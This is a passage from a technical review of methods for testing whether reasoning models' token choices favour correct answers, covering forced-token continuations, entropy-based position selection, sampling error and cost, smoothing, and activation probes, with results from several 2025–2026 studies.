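Other positions are uninformative because the model has almost no chance of success whatever it writes. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues sampled continuations from points along failed answers to hard maths problems. In more than half of those answers, the estimated success rate stayed at or below 10% at every point they checked. Choosing problems that the model sometimes solves avoids many of these positions, but the result then applies only to problems of medium difficulty.

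Many researchers therefore look for positions with high next-token entropy, where the model spreads its probability over several tokens. In their candidate-token study, Yang and colleagues calculated entropy from the ten most probable tokens and drew nearly all their positions from the 5% with the highest entropy. They considered only the first 8,000 tokens of each response and left out the first 100 tokens of the reasoning, where there is little context, and the last 100, where the model is usually just stating its answer.

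This rule finds positions with several candidates, but it limits what the test can show. When the probabilities are almost equal, the local gain over uniform choice must be small, even if the candidate values differ widely. The choice of positions can also affect rank agreement. In the same study, the model's probabilities ranked the candidates slightly better at positions with intermediate entropy than at those with the highest, so a finding from the most uncertain 5% of positions may not hold for the rest.

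Entropy also doesn't reliably show how much the choice of token matters. If a model gives two synonyms probabilities of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 nats, but both might lead to the same answers. With two other tokens at 0.95 and 0.05, the entropy is only 0.20 nats, yet their continuations could succeed 70% and 10% of the time. The probability of the chosen token also predicts little. Bigelow and colleagues found only a very weak positive correlation between the probability of the base token and the probability of an abrupt change at that position.

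Some evidence supports using the model's confidence. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) describes a method that uses confidence to decide where to branch. On a set of competition maths problems, 83% of the branching points fell during or right after a key reasoning step. However, the choice of token at a key step may make little difference to the answer.

Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, used the problem of synonyms to argue for a detector based on continuations. Their model had to decide, yes or no, whether two numbers in financial documents referred to the same fact. At one position, the model's probability was split between "company" and "company's", so the entropy was high, but the choice between them had little to do with that decision.

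Their detector takes a greedy answer and finds the five positions with the highest entropy. At each position, it replaces the original token with each of the three most probable alternatives and samples ten continuations at a temperature of 0.7. The position counts as a forking token if more than half of the continuations from at least one alternative reach a different final answer from the original. This requires up to 150 continuations per answer.

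The researchers used the detector to compare versions of Qwen3-8B with different training. When the model was trained on written explanations before reinforcement learning, its forking tokens included "different" and "annual", which relate directly to the task. Without that first stage, words such as "but" and "because" were more common among the forking tokens.

The detector improves on entropy alone, but it still uses entropy to choose which positions to check, so it can miss a consequential choice where entropy is fairly low. The only direct evidence that entropy misleads is one case study. Like Forking Paths Analysis, the detector flags changed answers whether or not they are better.

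A more serious problem is that the detector doesn't sample any continuations from the original token. Suppose the final answer is equally likely to be yes or no whichever token comes next. Each alternative then has a 38% chance of producing a different answer in at least six of its ten continuations. The chance that at least one of the three alternatives does so is about 76%, so the detector would usually report a forking token where the choice makes no difference. The procedure above avoids this by sampling from every candidate, including the original token.

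A researcher can divide the positions in an answer into bands by entropy and test some from each, which covers the whole answer without using most of the computation on near-certain tokens. Weighting each band's result by its share of all positions gives an average for the whole answer. The researcher has to set the rule for choosing positions before seeing the results, because picking the positions with the largest gains would make almost any model appear to favour the objective.

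### Choosing candidates

A probability threshold limits the test to tokens the model might actually write. Bigelow and colleagues gave the example of a story that begins "Billy woke up in a". The words "hotel", "spaceship" and "coconut" would each lead to a different story, but the model would hardly ever choose "coconut".

The threshold has a large effect on the number of candidates. At the 1% threshold that Yang and colleagues used, Qwen3-1.7B had an average of 5.4 candidates per prefix, while a reasoning model based on Llama had 15.3. The 5% threshold in Forking Paths Analysis would exclude many of these. Including one poor token with a probability of 1% can almost double the gain over uniform choice, as with token D in the three-token example, so it helps to repeat the calculation at several thresholds. A researcher who starts with the lowest threshold can do this by dropping candidates,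 without sampling again.

When the test compares the trained model with a reference model, the candidate list should include any token that either model gives enough probability, because training may have pushed a bad token below the threshold. Suppose the trained model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.66, 0.335 and 0.005, while the reference model gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With all three tokens in the list, the local gain over the reference model is about 0.09. A 1% threshold on the trained model alone would remove C and reduce the gain to about 0.03, even though avoiding C was the main benefit of the training.

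### Sampling and scoring the continuations

The token probabilities and the continuations should come from the same sampling settings. Yang and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and sampled from the full distribution. Ko and colleagues followed the model developers' recommendations, which for the Qwen3 models meant a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches the limit, here 0.8.

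In the three-token example, A and B together have a probability of 0.9, so a top-p of 0.8 would remove C. The probabilities of A and B would become 0.67 and 0.33, and the prefix value would rise from 0.60 to 0.63 even if the candidate values stayed the same. Both prefix values are correct, but for different sampling settings. A test of a deployed system should use the settings from its deployment.

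A length limit can lower the measured value of a good token. Yang and colleagues allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens and counted a continuation as wrong if it had no answer they could read and verify. Under this rule, a token that leads to slow but careful reasoning might score lower than one that leads to a quick guess. This may be what the researcher wants if the objective includes finishing on time. Otherwise, the report should give the share of unfinished continuations for each candidate.

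The limit can also distort comparisons between positions. On a set of hard competition problems, Ko and colleagues let the original answers run to 8,192 tokens but stopped the continuations at 4,096. A continuation from an early position could hit that limit while one from a later position had room to finish, so the measured success rate could rise at later positions just because there was less left to write.

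Scoring errors matter most when they differ between candidates. If a scorer misjudges 5% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, success rates of 70% and 30% become 68% and 32%, which narrows the gap but keeps the order the same. The order can change if one token tends to lead to a format the scorer cannot read. Neither more continuations nor the simulation in step 8 will correct this, so the researcher has to read some of the continuations from each candidate and check the scores by hand.

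In Forking Paths Analysis, the scorer sometimes treated different wordings of the same answer as different outcomes. The researchers also grouped answers they couldn't parse with those outside the six most common as "Other". An objective that scores answers only as correct or incorrect avoids some of these problems, but the scorer still has to recognise every acceptable wording of the correct answer.

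### Comparing the result with noise

The simulation in step 8 shows how much the candidates' estimated values would differ from noise alone. In the three-token example, with the same number of continuations for each token, the pooled success rate is 50%. Each run of the simulation draws new results for A, B and C as if each had a 50% chance of success, then recalculates the measure.

With ten continuations per token, the best and worst candidates in the simulations are at least 40 points apart about a quarter of the time, so the original gap of 40 points would be weak evidence. With 128 continuations per token, noise would almost never produce a gap that large. The simulated gain over uniform choice would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, while the measured gain is 10 points.

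Yang and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations of this kind across their 500 prefixes. For each prefix, they calculated the variance of the estimated candidate values, then averaged these variances over all prefixes. Every simulation gave a smaller average than the real data, so at least some candidates must have had different values. This doesn't show which prefixes had real differences, or that the model preferred the better tokens.

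To test for a preference, the researcher has to simulate the local gain. Even then, one prefix is not enough to show a general tendency, because three candidates would fall in the right order one time in six even if the model's probabilities were unrelated to the candidates' values.

*Cliff Tokens* shows how easily noise can make a token look consequential. Ko and colleagues sampled 64 continuations at every position and flagged a token when the estimated success rate fell by more than 10 points plus a margin for sampling error, which in practice meant a drop of at least 18 points. Depending on the model, between 9% and 48% of the flagged tokens had a probability above 99%, so they could hardly have changed the true success rate.

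Real drops of that size are impossible at such tokens. If a token has probability p and value Q, and the other tokens have an average value of Q′, then

V − Q = p × Q + (1 − p) × Q′ − Q = (1 − p) × (Q′ − Q)

A token with probability p can lower the success rate by at most 1 − p. If p is above 99%, the drop is at most one percentage point, because almost all continuations sampled before the token already begin with it. The flagged drops at these tokens were therefore probably noise. Even if the true success rate stayed at 50%, the rule would flag about one token in 360, and many answers contain hundreds of tokens.

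The researchers also sampled new continuations before and after the first flagged token in each failed answer, which helps tell real effects from noise. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of school maths problems, the success rate was 60% before the token and 23% after it. For Qwen3-4B, it was 38% before and 36% after, but only four answers contributed to that comparison. A researcher who picks a position because of its results should test it again with new continuations before making a claim about it.

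### Unusual text, split words and closed interfaces

Forcing an improbable token puts the model in a situation it rarely reaches on its own. The estimated Q is still correct by definition, but it may reflect how well the model recovers from a slip more than the choice it normally faces. In one Qwen3-4B answer that Ko and colleagues examined, the estimated success rate had fallen to 16%, then rose to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic. When a model can recover like this, a small difference in value between two tokens doesn't necessarily mean that both were sound choices.

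Tokens also don't always match words. A model may have one token for "unhappy" and another for "un", so it could write the same word in two ways. Both tokens might then appear as candidates and share the word's probability. The value of "un" would also be an average over every word the model might build from it. To compare words, the researcher can let the model finish each word and then group the continuations by their first word.

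If the researcher sends the prefix as text, the software may split it into different tokens from those the model originally produced, or merge the forced token with the text before it. The continuations would then start from a different sequence of tokens. Sending the numerical token identifiers instead prevents this.

Researchers who run a model on their own computers can read all its token probabilities and make it continue from any prefix. Some commercial interfaces allow neither. Bigelow and colleagues used a completion version of GPT-3.5, which continued whatever text they supplied, through an interface that returned probabilities for the most likely tokens. Many newer interfaces accept a conversation instead and may not let the user write the start of the model's reply.

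If the interface accepts a prefix but doesn't return probabilities, a researcher can estimate them by sampling the next token repeatedly. This is slow for rare tokens, since one with a probability of 1% would appear only about ten times in 1,000 draws. If the interface doesn't accept a prefix, the researcher has no equally direct substitute. They could paste the unfinished answer into a message and ask the model to continue it, but the model would then be responding to a request about the text, and the measured values would apply to that new prompt.

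## How many continuations are needed, and what do they cost?

A candidate value is an average over random continuations, so its error depends on how many of them the researcher samples. Each continuation scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the variance of a single score is p(1 − p). Averaging K independent scores divides the variance by K, so

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / K )

With a success probability of p = 0.5 and K = 128 continuations per candidate, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points. The variances add when two candidates are compared, so the standard error of their difference is 6.3 points. Halving either error takes four times as many continuations. The error for one candidate shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, to 2.7 points at p = 0.9 or 0.1 and 1.2 points at p = 0.98 or 0.02.

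These errors are large compared with the differences that single tokens usually make. A common standard is to collect enough data that a real difference d would be significant at the 5% level in 80% of experiments, which statisticians call 80% power. Each candidate then needs roughly

K = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors a difference must reach to be significant, and the 0.84 is the margin needed to reach it four times in five. For success rates near 50%, the formula gives these numbers:

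| True difference between two candidates | Continuations needed per candidate |
|---|---|
| 20 points | about 100 |
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 |
| 1 point | about 39,000 |

With 128 continuations per candidate, a true difference of 5 percentage points would be statistically significant in only about 13% of experiments. The difference would have to be about 18 points to be significant in 80% of them.

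### How noise widens the gap

Random errors partly cancel in an average, but they tend to widen the gap between the best and worst candidates, because the highest estimate is usually too high and the lowest too low. If five candidates all have a true success rate of 50% and each gets 128 continuations, the expected gap between the highest and lowest estimates is 2.33 standard errors, or about 10 points. With two equal candidates it is about 5 points, and with fifteen it is about 15. This makes it hard to compare gaps from models with different numbers of candidates, because the model with more candidates will tend to show a wider gap even if its tokens matter no more.

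The mean gap in the dataset from Yang and colleagues is 7.3 points, which is less than the 10 points that noise alone would produce for five candidates that all had a 50% success rate. This is probably because many of their prefixes had success rates far from 50%. Five equal candidates at 90% would have an expected gap of only about 6 points. At 40 of the 500 prefixes, all the candidates had the same estimate. With 128 continuations each, that is very unlikely unless almost all the continuations succeeded, almost all failed, or there was only one candidate.

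The researchers' 5,000 simulations ruled out noise as the whole explanation for the 7.3-point gap. But they tested the average variance rather than the gap itself, so they don't show how much of the gap is due to noise.

Variances are easier to correct than gaps, because the expected variance of the estimates is the true variance plus the noise variance. Suppose the estimates at a set of prefixes have a standard deviation of 5 points around each prefix's mean, with success rates near 50% and K = 128. Subtracting the noise variance of about 19.5 from the total variance of 25 leaves about 5.5, so the true values have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, less than half that of the raw estimates.

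Yang and colleagues also calculated the probability that each pair of candidates was in the right order. For the 729 pairs with an estimated difference of at least 8 points, the median probability was 97%. This is probably too high, because they assumed that, before any sampling, one candidate's success rate gave no information about another's at the same prefix. If candidates at the same prefix tend to have similar success rates, a large estimated difference is more likely to be due to chance. For example, if true differences had a standard deviation of 3 points and success rates were near 50%, an estimated lead of 8 points would be in the right direction only about 71% of the time.

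### Many positions with few continuations

Testing whether a model systematically favours an objective requires an accurate average of the local gain, but not an accurate value for every candidate. The local gain is the sum of the candidates' values, each weighted by the model's probability for that candidate minus the comparator's. These weights don't depend on the continuations, so unbiased estimates of the values give an unbiased estimate of the gain, even with one continuation per candidate (K = 1).

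In the three-token example, a researcher who samples one continuation from each candidate will get a very noisy estimate of the gain over uniform choice, with a standard error of 16 points. But the average over many repetitions is still the true gain of 10 points. The other measures are wrong on average:

- The true gap between the best and worst candidates is 40 points, but the expected estimate is 79. With one continuation each, the gap is 100 points unless all three succeed or all three fail.
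- The true shortfall from the best candidate is 10 points, but the expected estimate is about 30, because in most repetitions at least one candidate scores 1 and looks perfect.
- Correlations between probability and value shrink towards zero, since the noise adds variation in the estimated values that has nothing to do with the probabilities.

The researcher can estimate the shortfall more safely by splitting the continuations in half, using the first half to pick the best candidate and the second half to estimate that candidate's value and the prefix value. The estimate tends to be too low because the candidate picked may not be the best one, but lucky results in the first half no longer inflate it.

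Spreading the continuations out also makes the average gain more precise. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true gain across positions, σ the standard error of one position's estimated gain when K = 1, and M the number of positions. If the positions are independent, then

variance of the average gain = (τ² + σ²/K) / M

With n candidates per position and a total of B continuations, M equals B / (nK). The variance becomes

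n × (K × τ² + σ²) / B

For a fixed B, this increases with K, so K = 1 is best. The table shows the effect for a budget of 38,400 continuations, assuming that every position has three candidates with the same noise as in the three-token example and that the true gains have a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Continuations per candidate (K) | Positions | Standard error of the average gain |
|---|---|---|
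| 128 | 100 | 0.52 points |
| 16 | 800 | 0.23 points |
| 4 | 3,200 | 0.17 points |
| 1 | 12,800 | 0.15 points |

Most of the improvement comes before K reaches 1, and there are reasons to keep K slightly below 1. If every position needs its own answer, and writing that answer takes as much compute as one continuation, the best K in this example is about 2. A researcher also needs at least two continuations per candidate to distinguish real differences between candidates from noise.

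Under the same assumptions, even this design would need about 9,200 positions and 27,000 continuations to detect an average gain of half a point with 80% power. Detecting a half-point gain at a single position would take nearly as many continuations, about 25,000, and the result would apply only to that position.

Positions from the same problem are not fully independent. If a problem is hard for the model, its choices may be poor throughout the answer, so 12,800 positions from 100 problems contain less information than 12,800 positions each from a different problem. The standard errors should therefore come from resampling whole problems, as Yang and colleagues did for the confidence intervals in their main experiments.

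### Counting the tokens

The main cost is generating text. The number of new tokens is roughly

positions × candidates per position × K × average remaining length

The main dataset from Yang and colleagues had 500 positions and 2,715 candidates, with 128 continuations for each candidate, or 347,520 in total. Assuming an average of 5,000 tokens per continuation, that is about 1.7 billion tokens. The limit of 32,000 tokens per continuation puts the maximum at about 11 billion. The researchers also built three other versions, with different models or a different range of entropy, which brought the total to about 1.36 million continuations.

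Testing every token of a single answer can take as much sampling as the main dataset. If a 5,000-token answer has more than one plausible candidate at 30% of its positions, with an average of four candidates at each of these, there are 6,000 candidates to test and, at K = 128, 768,000 continuations to sample. The average position is halfway through the answer, so if the continuations end at about the same point as the original, they average 2,500 tokens each and total about 1.9 billion. With K = 1, the total would be 15 million.

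The total grows with the square of the answer's length, because a longer answer has more positions and more text to generate after each. Bigelow and colleagues reported that Forking Paths Analysis, which sampled 30 continuations per candidate on much shorter answers, used about a million tokens per answer, or about $2 with GPT-3.5. At the same price per token, the 5,000-token answer at K = 128 would cost about $3,800.

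Studies that need only the prefix value don't have to sample separately for each candidate, but they can still require many continuations. To check their training method, Wang and colleagues sampled about 5.9 million continuations, with 128 at each of nine points along thousands of answers. Depending on the method and the stage of training, the estimated success rate didn't change in 28% to 53% of the intervals between neighbouring points. This would rarely happen at intermediate success rates, so the outcome at many of these points was probably already close to certain, and much of the sampling there added little information.

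### Savings that keep the estimates unbiased

A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has processed in a key-value cache. All the continuations from one prefix can share this cache, so the model processes the prefix only once. In the main candidate-value dataset, the median prefix had 2,259 tokens, and each prefix had about 700 continuations on average. Without a shared cache, the model would have to process about 1.6 million prefix tokens for a typical position, which would waste time even though processing existing text is faster than generating new text. Sharing the cache doesn't change the probabilities, but the cache takes up memory, and sharing it doesn't reduce the computation needed to generate new tokens.

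When a model acts as an agent, its earlier tool calls or file edits may have changed the environment, so the environment has to be restored as well as the text. The agent training runs in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) did this by executing saved responses again instead of regenerating them. For the token test, this works only if the environment reacts the same way each time.

A researcher who tests every position in an answer can also reuse continuations, because the value of the token in the answer is the prefix value at the next position, which the researcher has to estimate anyway. In the 5,000-token example, this removes about one candidate in four. Neighbouring estimates then share some errors, and the standard error calculation has to account for this.

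The researcher also doesn't have to divide the continuations equally among the tokens. In the three-token example, the model gives B a probability of 0.3 and uniform choice gives it 0.33, so B's value hardly affects the gain. Giving about 50% of the continuations to A, 7% to B and 43% to C would reach the same precision with about a quarter fewer continuations. But the researcher has to set these shares before sampling and loses most of the information about B.

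### Stopping early

If none of the first 20 continuations from a candidate succeeds, its true success rate is probably below 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). If this happens for every candidate at a position, further sampling there is unlikely to reveal a large difference between them, and the researcher may do better to move to another position.

However, stopping as soon as a difference looks significant produces too many false positives. If the candidates are equal, a researcher who checks ten times during sampling will find a significant difference about 19% of the time, instead of 5%. Sequential tests keep the total false positive rate at 5% by using a stricter threshold at each check.

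Stopping sampling when a candidate is ahead also overestimates its lead on average, because a lucky run makes stopping more likely. The simplest protection is to use a small first batch to decide which positions to keep sampling, then calculate the result only from new continuations. That result covers only the positions that passed the first stage. Describing the whole answer also requires sampling some of the rejected positions and weighting them by the share of all positions that were rejected.

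### Wider spacing and smoothing

Success rates at neighbouring positions are usually similar, so some of the continuations from one position can help estimate the rate at the next. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this can reduce the computation needed to follow a model's answers over a whole text. Silico, an autonomous language model agent, carried out the research and wrote the paper's first draft under human direction.

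The data came from 100 multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters each. The researchers sampled at every token for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at every sentence for a reasoning model that writes longer answers. They used 200 continuations per candidate as a reference, and collecting the data took 1.77 billion tokens. They then tested how closely they could reproduce the reference with 5 to 100 continuations per candidate and gaps of up to 32 tokens between sampled positions.

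They measured accuracy with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. When an answer can only be right or wrong, this is the difference between the two success rates.

A more detailed analysis of two questions used 1,000 continuations per candidate. Most of the apparent movement from token to token disappeared, leaving a smooth answer distribution with a few abrupt changes. The error fell almost exactly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of continuations, as expected for independent samples. Small jumps in a plot based on 20 or 30 continuations are therefore mostly noise.

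Like the model in Forking Paths Analysis, the smoothing model divides the answer into segments at abrupt changes. Within each segment, it combines the answer counts from nearby positions, giving more weight to closer ones. Its settings are chosen by testing how well most of the continuations predict the rest. For Llama, the table shows how many times more continuations would be needed to reach the same accuracy without smoothing.

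| Continuations per candidate | Sampling every token | Sampling every fourth token |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 times | 5.0 times |
| 30 | 7.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 100 | 1.6 times | 1.0 times |

These are averages over the whole answer, and most of an answer is flat. Wide spacing does much worse near abrupt changes. With 30 continuations per candidate, the error within ten tokens of a change rose from 0.067 when the researchers sampled every fourth token to 0.159 when they sampled every sixteenth, which effectively missed the change. Smoothing helped around moderate changes but not larger ones, and around the largest it was slightly worse than the raw data. The smoothing model's 90% intervals were also far too narrow, containing the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time on the questions used to develop the method. The researchers recommend using the model's estimates without the intervals.

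Smoothing removes only some of the sampling that the token test needs. It combines estimates from neighbouring positions along one answer, which improves the estimated value of each prefix and therefore of each token in the answer. It cannot do the same for the tokens the model did not choose, because each begins a different text and has no neighbouring estimates to combine. A researcher could use smoothing to find promising positions, but would still have to sample the alternatives there in full.

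### Sampling by sentence

Testing sentences instead of tokens reduces the number of positions to sample from. If sentences average 20 tokens, the 5,000-token answer has 250 of them. Estimating the prefix value at each sentence boundary with 128 continuations takes about 80 million tokens, compared with 1.9 billion for testing every plausible token.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) describes earlier work by Bogdan and colleagues, who resampled alternative sentences to find which reasoning steps changed the outcome. The token test is hard to apply to whole sentences because a researcher can list the plausible next tokens but not all the plausible next sentences, so gain over uniform choice has no clear meaning for sentences.

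A researcher can still estimate the gain over a reference model without a list. The researcher draws some sentences from the trained model and others from the reference model, then has the trained model continue from all of them. The difference in average success between the two groups is an unbiased estimate of the gain. But it covers the whole sentence, so it can hide a good token choice followed by a bad one.

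The same paper mentions a method from Lanham and colleagues that cuts reasoning off early and has the model answer immediately. Each continuation then takes a few tokens instead of thousands. However, like a very short length limit, this can lower the measured value of a token that leads to careful reasoning.

### Predicting outcomes without sampling

A predictor that estimates the outcome from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, could save the most computation. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) trained such predictors on four reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The predictors covered six behaviours, including complying with harmful requests and preferring a smaller immediate reward.

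To create the training labels, the researchers generated ten responses to each prompt, cut each response off after every sentence, and sampled ten continuations from each cutoff point (30 for the smallest model, according to the appendix). The label was the share of continuations that showed the behaviour. They then trained a probe, a simple linear predictor, on activations from the end of each sentence.

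Labels of this kind are noisy. With a true rate of 50%, ten continuations give a standard error of 16 points, and even a perfect prediction of the true rate would differ from the label by 12 points on average. In one of the paper's examples, the smallest model had an estimated 70% chance of complying with a harmful request after an opening sentence that began with "Okay", and 40% after one that began with "Alright". That 30-point difference is 1.4 standard errors with ten continuations each. It is about 2.4 with 30 continuations each, which is stronger evidence, but the researchers chose the example for display.

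On new prompts, the probes' estimates differed from the labels by about 20 to 30 points for the three multiple-choice behaviours and typically by 10 to 20 for the other three. The probes correctly predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not in 64% to 91% of cases. Probes trained only on activations from final answers were much less accurate, especially early in the reasoning. A predictor for the token test should therefore be trained on unfinished texts like those it will be used on.

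Training a probe took seconds to minutes on an ordinary processor. Sampling the labels for one behaviour took 4 to 40 hours on up to four graphics processors. The method saves computing time only if the researcher reuses the probe on many more prefixes, and a change to the model may require new labels.

An error of 20 points is large compared with the few points that usually separate candidate tokens. Some of the error may be the same for every candidate at a prefix and so cancel when candidates are compared. A slightly more complex probe did work for choosing between sentences. The researchers had the smallest model write ten versions of each sentence and kept one based on the probe's score. The share of responses choosing the smaller immediate reward rose from 46% to 89% when they kept the highest-scoring version and fell to 5% when they kept the lowest. But these choices were between whole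 sentences, and their effect built up over entire responses. Probes trained directly on candidate tokens, as in Yang and colleagues' work, are closer to what the test requires.

Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with the networks that predict values during training. The standard network correctly predicted whether the success rate would rise or fall between two points in an answer 50% of the time early in training and 46% later. Their improved version did better, but in a controlled comparison it was right only 53% of the time, or 54% when they left out the noisiest changes.

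Prediction errors can also be more harmful than sampling noise of the same size. Noise in the continuations is unrelated to the model's token probabilities, so it averages out over many positions. A predictor reads activations that also help determine those probabilities, so it could learn to give high values to whatever tokens the model favours. The local gain would then be too high at every position, and adding positions would make the estimate look more precise without correcting the error.

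A researcher can correct for the predictor's bias by sampling real continuations at a random subset of positions. The researcher averages the sampled gain minus the predicted gain over the subset, then adds this to the average predicted gain over all positions to get an unbiased result. If the predictor is accurate, these differences vary little and a small subset is enough. With a poor predictor, the researcher needs nearly as many continuations as before.

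## Do token choices favour correct answers in reasoning models?

The most direct evidence comes from the candidate-token study by Yang and colleagues. They forced each plausible token in turn at hundreds of positions in the output of three reasoning models (models that write out long working before they answer). Where the models were most undecided, their more probable tokens did not clearly lead to correct answers more often than their less probable ones. But these positions are a small part of an answer, and the way the researchers chose them makes a preference for correct answers hard to detect.

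### The candidate-value dataset

The problems came from Big-Math, a large collection of maths problems whose answers a program can check. The researchers kept equal numbers of problems that the model had solved two, three, four, five and six times in eight attempts. For each problem, they used one position from one solution. Of the 500 solutions from Qwen3-1.7B, 252 ended in a correct answer and 248 in a wrong one.

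They repeated the procedure with Qwen3-8B and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on reasoning generated by the larger DeepSeek-R1. A fourth dataset used the same 500 Qwen3-1.7B solutions, but took positions between the 85th and 95th percentiles of entropy instead of the top 5%.

In the main dataset, the average gap between the best and worst candidates was 7.8 points in solutions that failed and 6.7 points in solutions that succeeded. The gap stayed between about 6 and 8 points throughout the first 8,000 tokens. Sampling noise inflates all these gaps, but there is no sign that the choice of token matters less later in the reasoning.

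### Does the more probable token do better?

The researchers compared several ways of scoring the candidates at a prefix. The simplest uses the model's log-probability for each token. The table shows this score's pairwise AUC, for which chance is 50%. It also shows the average shortfall from the best candidate, in percentage points, for always taking the most probable token and for picking a candidate uniformly at random.

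| Model | Candidates per prefix | AUC of log-probability | Shortfall, most probable token | Shortfall, uniform choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.4 | 50.9% | 3.46 | 3.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.3 | 48.2% | 4.12 | 3.86 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15.3 | 50.9% | 5.09 | 4.90 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, intermediate entropy | 3.4 | 54.9% | 2.81 | 2.75 |

At the most uncertain positions, the AUC is close to 50% for all three models. For Qwen3-1.7B, it is 50.9%, calculated from 729 pairs from 199 prefixes. Even if all those pairs were independent, the standard error would be about 2 points, so the result is consistent with no relation.

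The AUC depends on how large the differences in score are, as well as on the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order. Scoring the candidates by their probability rank keeps every pair in the same order but changes the AUC for Qwen3-8B from 48.2% to 52.5%. Rank scoring gives 52.4% for Qwen3-1.7B and 50.7% for the Llama model. A result that changes this much with the scoring scale is not good evidence of a preference in either direction.

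The shortfalls are easier to interpret. Noise inflates each one, but both rules are compared with the same best estimate, so the bias cancels when we subtract one shortfall from the other. The difference is the local gain from always taking the most probable token instead of choosing uniformly. It is +0.09 points for Qwen3-1.7B, −0.26 for Qwen3-8B and −0.19 for the Llama model. With 128 continuations per candidate, the standard errors are roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points, so none of these gains is clearly different from zero. For Qwen3-1.7B, a gain of more than about half a point is unlikely.

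There was also little to gain from choosing better tokens. For Qwen3-1.7B, a perfect choice at every prefix would have beaten uniform choice by an average of less than 3.55 points, since the 3.55-point estimate includes noise.

At intermediate entropy, the AUC of 54.9% suggests a weak preference for better tokens, but it is less precise because this dataset has fewer candidates per prefix and so fewer pairs to compare. The most probable token did no better there than a random candidate. The two results can differ because the AUC excludes pairs less than 8 points apart, while the shortfall includes every prefix.

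### What the near-chance scores leave open

The researchers chose positions where the model was undecided. This makes a preference harder to find, because it tends to exclude positions where the model strongly favours the better token. Suppose a model gives 98% probability to a token that leads to success 70% of the time and 2% to one that leads to success 40% of the time. Its local gain over uniform choice would be more than 14 percentage points, but the position would be very unlikely to enter the dataset because its entropy would be low.

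The 1% threshold for candidates also hides any preference the model expresses by giving bad tokens almost no probability. The study measures only whether the model favours the better tokens among those that remain, but most of the model's skill might come from ruling out the others.

Noise in the estimated values is another reason for caution, because it pulls ranking scores towards 50%. If a fraction q of the pairs have their true order, and the mistakes are unrelated to the model's probabilities, then

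observed AUC − 50% = (2q − 1) × (true AUC − 50%)

This correction would be tiny at the median confidence of 97% the researchers calculated for these pairs. Under the less favourable assumptions in the section on sampling costs, q was 71%. An observed AUC of 50.9% would then mean a true AUC of about 52%, and 54.9% would mean about 62%. So noise could be hiding a moderate preference at intermediate entropy, though probably not a large one at the most uncertain positions. Noise can't explain the near-zero local gains, because it doesn't bias them.

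The results also come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, working on maths problems that were moderately difficult for them. A larger model might choose better at the same kind of position, or it might be undecided less often.

### Do the model's activations predict the better token?

Yang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the model's internal activations contain information about candidate values. They appended each candidate to the prefix, ran the model, and recorded three kinds of activation at that token in every layer: the layer's full output, the output of its attention component (which brings in information from earlier tokens), and the output of its multilayer perceptron, or MLP (which processes each position separately).

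The researchers deliberately used simple probes. From the training data, they selected between 2 and 256 activations that correlated most with candidate value, then fitted a linear formula to predict how far each candidate's value was above or below the average at its prefix. They tested each probe on problems that were not in its training data.

| Model | Log-probability | Token embedding | Best MLP probe |
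|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.9% | 52.2% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.2% | 55.1% | 62.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.9% | 52.6% | 62.3% |

The middle column comes from a probe that was given only the token's embedding, the fixed list of numbers that represents it in every context. Any success there comes from some tokens being better on average across all problems. For Qwen3-8B, these average differences account for a noticeable part of the probe's result.

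The researchers ran two controls on Qwen3-1.7B, and both gave scores close to 50%. In one, they picked activations at random instead of by correlation. In the other, they shuffled the candidate values within each training prefix. The probe's score therefore depends on a real relation between particular activations and values. Only four activations were enough to reach 58.7% on this model.

The percentages are probably too high, though. The 58.7% for Qwen3-1.7B is the best result from 224 versions of the MLP probe, one for each combination of 28 layers and eight probe sizes. The researchers chose that version using the same test scores they report. The controls don't correct for this, because they cover only four versions that had already done well.

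A fairer test used activations chosen in advance on the intermediate-entropy positions, although these positions came from the same solutions. Two activations from layer 17 gave an AUC of 57.3%, compared with 54.9% for log-probability. Adding the next two from that layer lowered the AUC to 52.2%, and activations from layer 9 gave between 47.6% and 53.2%, depending on the number used and the fitting method. So some of the signal carries over to new positions, but not reliably.

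The model produces these activations only after it has read the candidate token, but it sets its next-token probabilities before then. To use the information in the activations, it would have to process each candidate first. The activations therefore don't show that the model has this information when it sets the probabilities and fails to use it. Some positions might look promising only once the token is in place.

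An additional test partly addresses this. The researchers took activations from the end of the prefix, before the model had processed any candidate, and multiplied each one by the corresponding number in the candidate's output vector. At the final layer, the model adds up such products (after rescaling) to get the score that determines the token's probability. One probe that weighted the products differently reached an AUC of 59.2%. At least some of the information therefore seems to be available in time to affect the choice, though this figure is also the best of many versions.

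Activations also contain information about how settled the outcome is. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used Forking Paths Analysis to estimate the distribution of final answers at different tokens, then trained linear probes to predict that distribution from the activations. They also tried to change the outcome by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model writes. The vector was the difference between two average activations.

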